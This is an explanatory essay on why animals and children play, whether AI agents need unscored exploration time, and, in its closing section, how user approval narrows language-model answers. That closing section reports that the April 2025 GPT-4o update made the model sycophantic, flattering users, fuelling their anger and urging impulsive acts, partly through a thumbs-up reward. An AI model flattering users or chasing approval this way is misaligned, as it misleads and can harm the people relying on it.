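The Princeton robot's behaviour reminded one researcher of a child, but scientists know little about what children or animals gain from play. Tests in several species have failed to support the idea that the young play to practise skills they will need as adults. There is better evidence that play improves coordination and survival in some young animals, and that young children play in ways that help them learn about cause and effect.

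### How to recognise play

A kitten stalking a piece of string moves much like a hunting cat, but it gets nothing to eat. The biologist Gordon Burghardt drew up five criteria for recognising such behaviour, partly because people tend to see play only in animals that remind them of themselves. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, counts behaviour as play only if it meets all five in at least one respect:

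1. It is not fully functional where it occurs, so at least part of it does nothing for the animal's survival at the time.
2. It is voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or unusually early in life.
4. The animal repeats it in a similar but not rigidly fixed form.
5. It starts when the animal is healthy, adequately fed and free from serious stress, although mild boredom may encourage it.

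A kitten chasing string meets all five criteria for play. String isn't food, nobody makes the kitten chase it, the hunt is incomplete, each pounce is a little different, and the kitten wouldn't play if it were frightened or starving.

Babies learning to walk also meet the criteria for play, as do some unlikely animals. Burghardt describes a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington that shook old shoes like a dog with a slipper, without trying to eat them. It also pulled handkerchiefs out of a keeper's pocket and tried to keep them.

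Exploration and play often occur together but are different. A kitten sniffing a new box is exploring it to find out what it is. Once the box is familiar, the kitten may start leaping in and out of it, which is play. Practice differs from play because it is repetition for the sake of improvement, like repeating scales before a piano exam. A cat asleep in the sun is relaxed but isn't playing, because it isn't repeating any behaviour. A caged animal pacing the same few steps is repeating something useless, but the pacing is too rigid to be play and often indicates stress.

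It is harder to say whether a child who repeats a puzzle for praise is playing. If the child does it willingly, it meets Burghardt's second criterion, which requires only one of several features, such as being voluntary. Under a stricter definition, in which play must be done for its own sake, the child is working for a reward. An observer could test this by seeing whether the child continues after the adult leaves the room, although many children probably enjoy both the puzzle and the praise.

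*The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison et al., 2020) found that captive otters juggled stones more when they were probably hungry. Either juggling is not always play, or the fifth criterion for play is too strict.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation for play is practice. In 1898 the philosopher Karl Groos argued that young animals need play to perfect instinctive behaviour such as hunting, fighting and courting. If he was right, animals that play-fight more should become better fighters.

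But practice doesn't explain all play. In Scientific American's *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, the zoologist Lynda Sharpe describes young elephants sliding down a bank on their haunches and crashing into one another, though adult elephants have no obvious need to slide down banks.

In *Mammalian play* (2001), Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff offered an explanation that fits the elephants better. They proposed that play trains animals for sudden, unexpected losses of control, such as a fall. While playing, animals deliberately put themselves at a disadvantage by relaxing control of their movements or getting into awkward positions, and then recover. This would teach them varied ways to regain their balance and help them cope emotionally with a shock. On this account, play should improve flexibility and recovery more than any particular adult skill.

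Play may also help the young discover causes. A child who presses every button on a toy may learn which one makes the noise. If this is an important function of play, children should play most with things whose workings are unclear and learn from doing so.

### Testing the practice theory

Meerkats are a good species for testing whether play-fighting is practice for real fights. In a meerkat group, a dominant pair produces about 80% of the young, so a meerkat usually has to win a fight for dominance to breed. Sharpe followed 45 wild pups from eight litters in the Kalahari Desert throughout their lives. The pups played for only about 6% of their waking day.

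Sharpe (2005) found in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* that play-fighting did not make meerkats better at fighting later. Those that won dominance had played no more often or successfully than the littermates they defeated.

Play didn't seem to make meerkats friendlier. Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007) describes a pup called Mimi that played twice as much as her littermate Elf but attacked other pups just as often. Frequent players did not babysit more or stay longer with the group. When young adults left home in small parties, they were no more likely to go with their favourite playmates than with others.

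These results are strong evidence that more play-fighting doesn't make a better fighter, at least in meerkats. They are weaker evidence that pups learn nothing from play-fighting, because every pup played and a small amount might have been enough. Testing this would require comparing them with meerkats that never played, but Sharpe concluded that preventing play would disrupt the animals' lives so much that the results would be impossible to interpret.

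Sharpe also concluded that play is unlikely to serve these purposes in any mammal, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one species. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* found that pigs that had play-fought with many partners had fewer skin wounds after a later one-on-one contest. But the number of partners was only one of several measures of play-fighting, and most of the others were not linked to injuries.

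Studies of hunting haven't supported the practice theory either. According to Scientific American, grasshopper mice that played more were no better at catching crickets, and coyote pups showed a similar result. In one experiment, kittens wore goggles that distorted their vision so that they couldn't see to play. In another, some kittens grew up without toys. Neither group was worse at catching mice as adults. Knowable Magazine reports that experiments have generally not supported the theory that play teaches important skills. Allison and colleagues, for example, found that the otters keenest on juggling stones were no faster at getting food out of puzzles.

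Hunting and fighting may be poor tests of whether play serves as practice. Cats have strong hunting instincts and get plenty of practice on real prey. Still, Sergio and Vivien Pellis found little support for the idea that play-fighting is a rehearsal for combat, even when they examined the behaviour in detail, according to an American Scientist review of a book on animal play.

### Animals that did benefit

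Other studies have found that animals that play more do better later. Belding's ground squirrels play for only a few weeks. Those that play more are better at balancing on a horizontal stick, and females that play more raise more young in their first breeding season. Wild foals that play more are more likely to survive to age one.

Such correlations are easy to misread, because well-fed animals play more and are also more likely to thrive. In one experiment, young meerkats given extra food more than doubled their rate of play. *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)* points out that the causation can also be reversed, since an animal that is already well coordinated may find it easier to play. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) addressed both problems in wild macaques and found that active play helped the monkeys learn physical skills faster. But the monkeys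 that played more also grew more slowly.

*Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos* (Fagen and Fagen, 2009) reports observations of young bears in Alaska between 1985 and 1994. Cubs that played more were more likely to survive to independence. The cubs' condition, litter size, the salmon supply and their mothers' characteristics did not fully explain the difference, although cubs could still have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as undetected illness.

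An experiment can control for hidden differences better than observation can. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups of seven. In one group, an observer walked towards young squirrels whenever they played, until the play stopped. In another, an observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. The third group was left alone. The final sample was 115 squirrels.

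To measure caution, a person walked towards each squirrel from about 20 metres away and recorded how close they got before it ran. The squirrels became more cautious over the first two weeks above ground, but those whose play had been interrupted did not become as cautious as the others. They also tended to notice the person later, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment has a flaw, however. The researchers walked towards the squirrels both to interrupt play and, later, to test caution, so squirrels that a harmless person had approached many times may simply have become less afraid of people. The group disturbed between bouts of play was meant to control for this, but Ryan and colleagues describe those disturbances as relatively infrequent and mild. A test with a model predator, or an interruption that didn't involve people, would give a clearer answer.

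### Rats that grew up without play

Laboratory rats are among the most playful animals, and researchers can control their upbringing more closely than that of wild animals. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which young rats grew up alone and then learned that one choice earned a reward. When the researchers switched the reward to a different choice, these rats were more likely than normally raised rats to persist with the old one. Rats allowed an hour of social play each day adapted better, though not quite as well as normally raised rats.

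This is some of the best support for the idea that play builds flexibility, but a rat raised alone also misses grooming, warmth and company, which the daily hour provided too. To separate the effects of play from these, some researchers raised rats with drugged companions that would not play. Scientific American reports that these rats also grew up to overreact in tense social situations, either attacking or fleeing. Their companions were not normal, but the result makes loneliness a less likely explanation.

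Rats raised alone had weaker inhibitory signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps an animal stop an unsuitable response. The hour of play improved their flexibility but did not restore those signals. More play is not always associated with better coping. St John Wallis and colleagues cite a study in which mice that were more playful when young were later more anxious and explored less.

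### Pretend play in children

Many psychologists and teachers have regarded pretend play as essential for children. *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (Lillard et al., 2013) reviewed the evidence for this view and two alternatives. Pretend play might be one of several ways to develop an ability, or it might be a by-product of something else that helps, such as an attentive parent who both pretends with a child and talks to them a lot.

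"The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development", a 2013 review, found little good evidence that pretend play is essential. For language, storytelling and control of emotions, the research was too weak to show whether pretend play is essential, is one of several routes to the same development, or merely accompanies other causes. For reasoning, pretending could help, but other methods worked as well. There was no compelling evidence that it improved problem solving. Some apparent benefits for creativity disappeared when the testers did not know which children had been playing, which suggests that the testers' expectations had influenced the scores.

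Later experiments have been mixed. St John Wallis and colleagues describe five that tested whether play helps children switch between rules for sorting cards:

| Activity | Length | Improved switching? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend play | 8 weeks | Yes |
| Physical play | One 9-minute session | Yes |
| Role play led by adults and children | 7 weeks | Yes |
| Acting out different roles | 6 weeks | No |
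| Fantasy play led by adults, or games without pretending | 5 weeks | No |

The successful studies tested children at the end of the programme and did not check whether the improvement lasted. Researchers may also learn little about free play from adult-led programmes, because a child who pretends on a researcher's schedule is doing something closer to a lesson. But if children were left entirely to themselves, it would be hard to control how much they played or what they played.

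### How children investigate causes

Some researchers have studied what children do during play, rather than looking for benefits months or years later. In *Serious Fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed preschool children a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Some children saw both levers pressed together and both toys appear, so they couldn't tell which lever controlled which toy. Others saw the levers pressed separately. The researchers then brought out a new box and let the children play with either box.

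Children who had seen the levers pressed separately mostly turned to the new box, while those who had seen them pressed together spent more time with the old one. If novelty alone had attracted them, both groups would have preferred the new box, so the second group seem to have chosen the old box because they had not yet worked out how it worked.

Children sometimes also invent a suitable test. In *Where Science Starts*, Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) showed preschoolers a toy that lit up when certain beads touched it, then gave them two beads joined together. About half of the children who had learned that only some beads worked pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately. Almost none did so if they had learned that every bead worked, in which case separating the pair would have taught them nothing.

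These experiments show that children's play can be an efficient way to get information. The researchers did not follow the children long enough to show whether those who play more understand causes better when they are older.

Teaching can reduce this kind of investigation. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions, including a tube that squeaked. An adult told children in one group that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. Other children saw her make it squeak apparently by accident, saw an interrupted demonstration, or saw no demonstration.

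The children who had been given a complete lesson spent less time playing with the toy, tried fewer actions and discovered fewer of its other functions. The children whose lesson was interrupted had been taught the same things up to that point, so the shared part of the lesson can't explain the difference. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children take a complete lesson, but not an interrupted one, as evidence that there is nothing else to find, since a helpful teacher would have shown them the rest.

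This inference is reasonable and often useful. A child learning to use a fork doesn't need to investigate everything else a fork can do. But it also means that accurate instruction can reduce discovery, even when nobody forbids exploring.

Much play looks inefficient. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave four- and five-year-olds simple tasks such as fetching objects and searching for them. The children acted efficiently when a task was presented as practical, but when it was presented as play, they took on extra effort that didn't help them succeed. They also judged that other people were playing if those people made a task needlessly difficult.

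Chu and Schulz suggest that setting oneself odd problems may help learning in the long run, because solving them can produce ideas and plans that would not otherwise come up. That would explain why children hop to the kitchen or decide that the floor is lava. But the experiments show only that children choose the extra effort, so the long-term benefit is still a hypothesis.

### Childhood as a time for wide search

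In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a broader explanation for why children can spend so much time playing. She argues that a long, protected childhood lets people explore widely before they have to use what they know to make a living. Adults provide food and safety, so a child's failed experiments do relatively little harm. As people grow up, their exploration becomes narrower and more efficient.

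Gopnik compares this to simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The search usually accepts improvements, but it also accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T is the "temperature". If Δ is 1, the search accepts the change about 61% of the time when T is 2, but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. Starting hot allows it to leave a mediocre solution and look elsewhere, and cooling lets it settle on a good one. A search that started cold could get stuck in the first dead end, like the goal-driven robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

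An experiment in *When Children Are Better (or at Least More Open-Minded) Learners than Adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) supports part of this account. Four- and five-year-olds and adults watched objects being placed on a machine that sometimes lit up. In one condition, the examples showed that the machine lit up only when two particular objects were on it together. The participants then saw new objects. One failed to activate the machine three times by itself, but the machine lit up when that object was paired with another.

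If the machine still needed two objects, both were probably responsible, and children were more likely than adults to draw that conclusion. Adults tended to assume that the second object alone was responsible, as if the earlier examples had not changed their expectations about how such machines behave.

In a follow-up, Gopnik and colleagues (2017) found that preschoolers learned the unusual physical rule better than school-age children, who did better than adolescents and adults. But preschoolers and adolescents were the most flexible when the unusual rule was about people's behaviour, so openness doesn't simply decline with age in every subject.

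The adults' mistake was sensible, because a single cause is usually enough to make a household machine work, and expecting one will often save time. Children did better because the experiment used an unusual rule. They learned it by watching somebody else place the objects, not through play. The experiment is good evidence that young children consider unusual explanations more readily than adults do, but only indirect evidence that childhood play is useful.

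Giron and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Changes in Exploration Resemble Stochastic Optimization*, tested the cooling analogy more directly with 281 people aged 5 to 55. In the study's task, people became less random with age, but they also became better at using one result to predict others, and their interest in uncertain options changed. Most of the change came during childhood, and adults ended up with efficient strategies.

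### Children, adults and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared children, adults and AI agents in Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, find food and water, and try to stay alive. The 26 children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults learned what the buttons did but were not told of any goal or score. They could play for up to 20 minutes.

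The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. The first earned a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the second earned one for experiencing varied situations. The third earned points for staying healthy and for achievements such as making a new tool. A fourth agent acted at random.

Adults explored better than the curiosity-driven agents on every measure, including achievements and the share of the map visited. Adults also did better than the children on every measure except breadth, which was how thoroughly players completed the easier achievements before harder ones. The agents needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar performance. The agent rewarded for achievements did about as well as adults on achievements per game, but its reward measured nearly the same thing.

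Lidayan and colleagues then checked whether three measures that researchers use as curiosity rewards tracked how well people explored:

| Measure | What it captures | Linked to people's achievements? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | The variety of situations a player has been in | Yes |
| Empowerment | How much a player's actions can affect what happens next | Yes |
| Information gain | How much new experience a player gets from each action | No consistent link |

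The links with entropy and empowerment were statistically significant at the 5% level, so they would be unlikely to appear by chance if there were no relationship, but they were not necessarily strong. Information gain may have failed to show a significant link because a player can try many new actions that do nothing. Children matched adults on information gain but achieved less, which would fit a habit of trying things without much regard for whether they work.

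The links with entropy and empowerment may also result partly from how the researchers calculated these measures. They defined a situation partly by what a player was carrying, so making a new tool put the player in a new situation. They also added up empowerment over all situations, so visiting more of them could raise the total. Entropy and empowerment may therefore have measured success in the game as well as whatever motivated people to explore.

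Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety might be a better guide early in exploration, and control might be better later. This is a reasonable idea for designing agents, but the researchers did not manipulate the human players' goals.

The strongest reported correlation, 0.8, was between how often children stated a goal to themselves while playing, such as needing to find meat, and how many achievements they unlocked per game. The analysis was exploratory and included only ten children, so it needs repeating, but the result would make sense if children explored best by setting their own goals. Experience may also matter, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft.

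### Whether the cost of play implies a benefit

Biologists expect play to have a function largely because it takes time and energy. In replies to readers of her blog post *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), Sharpe notes that young mammals typically spend 3–8% of their time playing. Play uses from about 1% of the daily energy budget in white-tailed deer to 4–9% in cats. Pronghorn fawns use only about 2%, but they would have been 7% larger at weaning if that energy had gone into growth.

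Play can also be deadly. Sharpe cites a study of South American fur seals in which pups spent only 6% of their time playing, yet the researcher saw sea lions catch 26 pups, 85% of which were playing at the time. Taken at face value, those figures mean that a minute of play was more than 80 times as dangerous as a minute of anything else. The true difference may be smaller, because attacks on pups playing in the open may be easier to notice.

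Play is risky, so natural selection should tend to eliminate it unless it brings some advantage. But this argument doesn't establish what the advantage is or that it comes later in life. Play might help immediately, for example by keeping a young animal physically fit. It might also be a by-product of curiosity, a theory that St John Wallis and colleagues discuss. In that case, selection could preserve play because curiosity is useful, even if play adds little.

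*Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, considers it unlikely that play is just a by-product, because it is so widespread and demands so much of animals, but acknowledges that few studies support any particular theory. It is therefore reasonable to think that play is usually useful to animals. Direct evidence of a later benefit is much more uneven, and it is stronger for coordination, survival and social coping than for the hunting and fighting that play often resembles.

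## Whether machines have the reasons animals have to play

*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that even if play helps young animals, machines may not need it because they can acquire knowledge in ways that animals can't. Branwen also wrote *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, which proposes giving machines unscored time to explore. Despite their apparent conflict, both essays value exploration only for the reward it brings later. The argument against play works well for facts that are the same everywhere but poorly for those a machine can only discover on the spot.

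### The copying argument

Branwen's example is a kitten that trips over its own paws while pouncing. An adult cat that hunted so badly would starve, so the kitten has to learn early. Branwen compares it with a "catbot", a robot cat controlled by a neural network. The argument has five premises:

1. Animals play because nobody can copy the skills in an adult's brain into a newborn's.
2. Engineers can copy a network's trained weights exactly, so a new catbot starts with everything earlier ones learned.
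3. Catbots can pool their experience, because the records from each can train the network they all share.
4. People have already done a great deal of exploring and recorded it.
5. Where exploring is still useful, training for reward will produce it, so nobody has to build in curiosity.

The first premise depends on the idea that play is practice for adult skills, which studies of meerkats, coyotes and cats have not supported. But Branwen's conclusion doesn't require play to be practice. If play instead teaches an animal to recover from a fall, engineers can copy that ability from an earlier machine too, though they can't copy knowledge that no earlier machine had, such as how one particular body moves.

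Branwen accepts that catbot bodies will differ slightly, and relies on domain randomisation to handle the differences. A simulator changes its settings in every training episode, so the network never practises with quite the same body twice and has to learn to adapt quickly. OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl, which turns a Rubik's cube, learned this way, as did Google DeepMind's football-playing robots. Branwen expects a catbot to adjust to a new body within seconds or minutes.

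However, a simulator can only prepare a robot for the kinds of variation its designers included. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) explain why some learning has to happen after birth or deployment. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. But a person might be born in the Arctic and need to know about polar bears and building with ice, or be born in Africa and need to know about lions and building with mud. In a rich environment, an agent could need far more knowledge than it can hold, so it has to learn what its own circumstances require.

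Pooling experience has a similar limit, because robots can't share information that none of them has gathered. Branwen points out that people can exchange only a small part of what they know through language, while catbots could exchange complete records. A fleet could even explore without any curious members if each robot acted on a different guess about the world until it succeeded or broke, and the shared network learned from the results. But even if a thousand robots had pooled everything there is to learn about doors in general, they would still have to find out which door is locked in a building none of them has entered.

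Human data has gaps too. Branwen suggests that people have recorded so many experiments, including hundreds of thousands of years' worth of video, that a network may not need to do its own. But those videos show human bodies, and Silver and colleagues note that a robot that learns by watching a hand must still work out how its own movements correspond to the hand's. They add that a new disease or technology may require language that no collection of text contains yet.

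Branwen qualifies the argument in a later essay, *LLM Daydreaming*, asking why language models had absorbed so much human knowledge without making a breakthrough. One possible reason is that they do no thinking in the background. Branwen proposes a program that repeatedly picks two random facts, then has one model look for a link between them and another judge the result. The program would store the good ideas and use them in later combinations. Most pairs would lead nowhere, and Branwen guesses that the process could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use.

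The mathematical results of 2026 have made the essay's starting point out of date, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from agents working on an assigned problem. The proposal is still compatible with copying, because Branwen expects one expensive system to do the wasteful search and produce training data for many cheaper models.

### Whether reward alone produces curiosity

Branwen's last premise comes from Silver and colleagues, who propose that all the abilities that make up intelligence can arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that acts to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts and remember where it buried them, so it needs no separate goal for seeing or remembering. Branwen applies the same reasoning to curiosity.

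*Emergent Exploration*, a blog post, gives a simple example. An agent can stay in place A, which always pays 0, or try place B, which always pays either 1 or −1, with equal probability. If it tries B and the reward is bad, it can go back to A. Over L steps, trying B therefore earns an average of

0.5 × L + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5(L − 1)

This is more than zero whenever L is greater than 1, so an agent that maximizes only reward will explore B if it has at least two steps. The average gain over 20 steps is 9.5.

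Branwen adds that curiosity develops only if there is something to learn, the agent can remember and use it, and the agent will last long enough to make up for what it gave up by exploring. Rentschler and Roberts found much the same in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes. On their scale from 0 (random play) to 1 (perfect knowledge), the agent scored 0.67 when each grid lasted 30 episodes on average and about zero when the grid changed after every episode. Its score fell to 0.12 when they cut its memory from 1,024 tokens to 256, and to 0.41 when they trained it without counting rewards from later episodes.

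A machine could investigate surprises without anything like human curiosity. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes the drive that evolution gave people, who enjoy curiosity for its own sake, from the useful behaviour of investigating surprises, which might be all a machine needs. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on superintelligence, suggests that a very capable AI would probably calculate the value of information instead of relying on such a drive. It could learn from past cases that odd patches of ground sometimes hide something useful, and investigate them when doing so took little effort.

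A commenter on Soares's post asks how a machine would become capable enough to make such calculations. A curiosity drive might be useful during training even if the finished machine could do without one. *Emergent Exploration* similarly concedes that, although a trained agent may explore without any built-in incentive, training may never produce that agent unless designers build some exploration into the training.

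A single reward may also have to serve two conflicting purposes. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of designing a bird's brain so that the bird learns to sing. Rewarding better songs would help the bird learn, but it would also affect whether the bird sings or looks for food. A beginner sings badly and gets little reward for it, so it could give up singing when it most needs practice.

### How free-play periods would work

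Branwen's free-play proposal deals with a similar conflict, in which a machine loses reward by exploring before it knows what it is doing. Dactyl starts each episode with a cube in its hand, and dropping it brings a penalty and ends the episode. Stretching and shaking the hand might reveal a lot about how it moves but would also drop the cube, so Dactyl never learns to do it. The football robots have a similar problem, because a robot that spends the first few seconds testing its kick falls behind.

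Free play suspends the penalty at the start, but the agent still learns from later rewards which early actions were useful. The method doesn't need a measure of novelty, so a noisy television would not attract the agent unless watching it helped with the task.

Suspending the penalty doesn't put a dropped cube back in the hand. Branwen considers four ways to handle irreversible mistakes:

- Do nothing special, so that the agent learns to explore only as far as it safely can.
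- Reset the environment after the free period, which is possible only in a simulator.
- Tell the agent whether it is in a free period, so that it can explore boldly in simulation and cautiously, or not at all, in reality.
- Vary the length of the free period at random, and let the agent work out from the lack of reward whether it is in one.

The last option is risky when rewards are rare. A warehouse robot that gets no reward until it packs an order can't tell an unscored period from ordinary work, so it might take real risks by mistake.

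Branwen suggests that half of all training episodes have no free period and that most of the rest have a short one, around 3% of the episode. In a five-minute football match, that is about ten seconds, which may be long enough to test a leg but not to explore a building.

The proposal is also limited to learning within an episode, so it gives an agent no reason to give up reward in one episode for knowledge that would help only in later ones. Branwen calls the missing ability "deep exploration" and gives the example of carrying out a long plan to reach a rare situation just to see what happens there.

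Given these limits, the two essays are consistent. A free period offers no bonus for discovery, so a robot that already knew everything useful would not learn to do anything in particular with it. The copying essay argues that machines need not relearn what others already know, and the free-play essay proposes giving them time to find out what is different about their current situation. But the free-play essay also weakens the claim that reward alone will produce useful curiosity, because the timing of rewards and penalties can prevent that curiosity from developing.

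### Tests of unscored exploration

Stadie, Yang and colleagues tested something close to free play in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018). That was five years before the date that Branwen's *‘RL exploration’ directory* gives for the free-play proposal, though Branwen knew of nobody who had tried it. The researchers started with RL², a method in which a network's memory carries over from one episode to the next. Their version, E-RL², gives the network the rewards in a few early episodes but sets them to zero when calculating how to change its weights.

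Stadie and colleagues compared E-RL² with three other methods in Krazy World, a grid where the agent has to work out which squares give a reward, which kill it and sometimes even which way its controls move it. The agents had three episodes to explore each of 64 new grids, and their scores came from the next two. E-RL² had the best final score, although its results varied the most early in training. Ordinary RL² did poorly, often because it found one rewarding square and stopped looking for others. In a set of mazes, E-RL² solved many, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

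*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that zeroing the reward also gives the agent less feedback to learn from, so it is most useful when an easy immediate reward would otherwise discourage exploring.

Other researchers have used related setups. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020), an agent gets an episode to explore before the episodes that count. The paper describes training both exploration and exploitation on the rewards from the later episodes as common. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a question several times, reflecting after each attempt. They normally reward every attempt, but found that not rewarding designated exploratory attempts helped on ASearcher, which requires many rounds of searching.

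These experiments support the general idea, but they leave whole episodes or attempts unscored. In Krazy World, an agent that died while exploring got a fresh start in the next episode. Branwen's version leaves only the start of a single episode unscored, so a dropped cube would stay dropped when scoring began.

### Ten levers

A simple example shows how time, penalties and copying affect the value of exploring. A machine faces ten unfamiliar levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 per pull, while the others give nothing. It also has a safe lever that always gives 0.3. If it searches, it tries the unfamiliar levers one at a time until it finds the one that gives a reward, then keeps pulling it.

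With 20 pulls, a machine that searches for the paying lever loses an average of 4.5 pulls to failures and earns 15.5, compared with 6 from the safe lever. With 5 pulls, both choices earn an average of 1.5, because half the time the machine never finds the paying lever. It would earn slightly more, 1.62, by switching to the safe lever after two or three failures.

A machine at the start of training may never discover that searching increases its reward. Even when it finds the best lever, it hasn't yet learned to go back to it. If it keeps choosing among the ten at random, it earns 0.1 per pull, so training pushes it towards the safe lever. Norman found this problem in a similar test, with a safe lever that gave 0.5 and others that gave 0 on average. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe lever, which earned exactly 50 over 100 pulls. Norman's two-policy method averaged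 127.7. RL² did well when the safe lever gave nothing, so the safe reward caused the problem.

Now suppose each wrong pull loses 3 points. The search makes 4.5 wrong pulls on average and loses 13.5 points on them, so over 20 pulls it earns only 2 and the machine should stay with the safe lever. But if the machine first gets nine unscored pulls, it can try nine levers and identify the one that pays, since if all nine fail it must be the tenth. It then earns 20 points, 14 more than the safe lever would have given, and training credits that gain to the unscored pulls that made it possible.

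In the table, the unscored pulls carry no penalty. For the hundred copies, one machine searches first and tells the others what it found.

| Situation | Safe lever | Search, no penalty | Search, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pulls | 1.5 | 1.5 | −9 |
| 20 pulls | 6 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 9 unscored pulls, then 20 scored | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 pulls, the first 9 unscored | 3.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 copies, same paying lever (average per copy) | 6 | 19.96 | 19.82 |
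| 100 copies, different paying levers (average per copy) | 6 | 15.5 | 2 |

Free play is most valuable when the time would otherwise go to waste, as when a robot is waiting for its first order. If the nine unscored pulls replace scored ones, the machine earns 11, which is better than the 6 it would get by avoiding the penalty but worse than the 15.5 it could earn by searching when mistakes carry no penalty. Free play also can't help if a wrong pull jams the machine permanently. Trying even one unfamiliar lever would then earn an average of 2 from the 20 scored pulls, so the machine should not try any.

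Free play also prepares a machine only for the kinds of task it trains on. Once it has found the lever that earns points, it has no reason to learn what the others do. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, distinguish exploring for a small set of possible rewards from exploring for any reward. They prove that the known worst-case amount of exploration needed to prepare for any reward can't be substantially reduced. A machine that might later get points for any lever would have to test all ten.

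### When copying is enough

If the lever that gives the reward is in the same place for all hundred copies, one copy's search can save each of the other 99 an average of 4.5 wasted pulls. If a person has already recorded the lever's location, none of the copies needs to search.

However, one machine has to search first. With the penalty, its expected reward is 2 instead of 6, while each of the others gains 14. A machine trained only to maximise its own reward would not go first, even though the fleet would earn much more in total. Its operators would have to reward the fleet's total, give one machine a free period, or order it to search.

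If a different lever gives the reward for each copy, sharing the locations is useless. The copies can still share a good way to search, which includes remembering failures and stopping at the first success. Partial patterns also help. If experience shows that lever 3 gives the reward at half the sites and the other levers are equally likely at the rest, a machine that tries lever 3 first earns an average of 17.5. If the lever that gives the reward always has a red handle, the copies need only learn that rule.

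Copying can replace exploration when somebody has already found the answer, the machine can store and use it, and it still holds where the machine is working. The answer can be a general rule if the machine can work out how to apply it. Copying is not enough when the important facts are local and hidden, when they change before reports of them reach the machine, or when nobody has looked for them. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the machine has enough time left to use what it finds and can survive its mistakes.

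## How user demand narrows what language models say

A language model learns from an enormous record of what people have tried and written, so it could in principle give many different answers to an open question. Chat assistants usually give only a few typical answers even when many would be valid, a problem researchers call mode collapse. Training a model to please people contributes to it. But several studies from 2026 found that much of the variety is lost earlier, while the model is learning to imitate example answers, and that some of the sameness is present even before that.

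### How demand reaches a model

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, a company has to decide which answers are good, and people's likes and dislikes affect that decision in several ways.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user approval can influence both what ChatGPT learns and which version ships. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply part of the reward. Before a release, OpenAI also tests the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the model.

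Developers also pay raters to score large numbers of answers, then use the scores in preference tuning, often by training a reward model to predict them.

Some public leaderboards rank models by people's votes between two answers, which gives developers a reason to train for whatever voters like. Customers who leave for a more agreeable competitor would create a similar incentive. Both pressures could narrow a model's answers, but this is an inference from incentives, which aren't enough to establish the size of the effect.

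### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable answers.

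OpenAI's update did well on the standard tests before release, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

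OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much user ratings contributed. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem in the two days after the update. People may like an agreeable answer when they read it but come to dislike the model after a weekend of such answers.

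Sycophancy differs from mode collapse because a sycophantic model may give opposite answers to two users who disagree, which could even make its answers more varied overall. The case shows that approval can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't want, but not that approval makes answers more alike.

### Why preference tuning narrows answers

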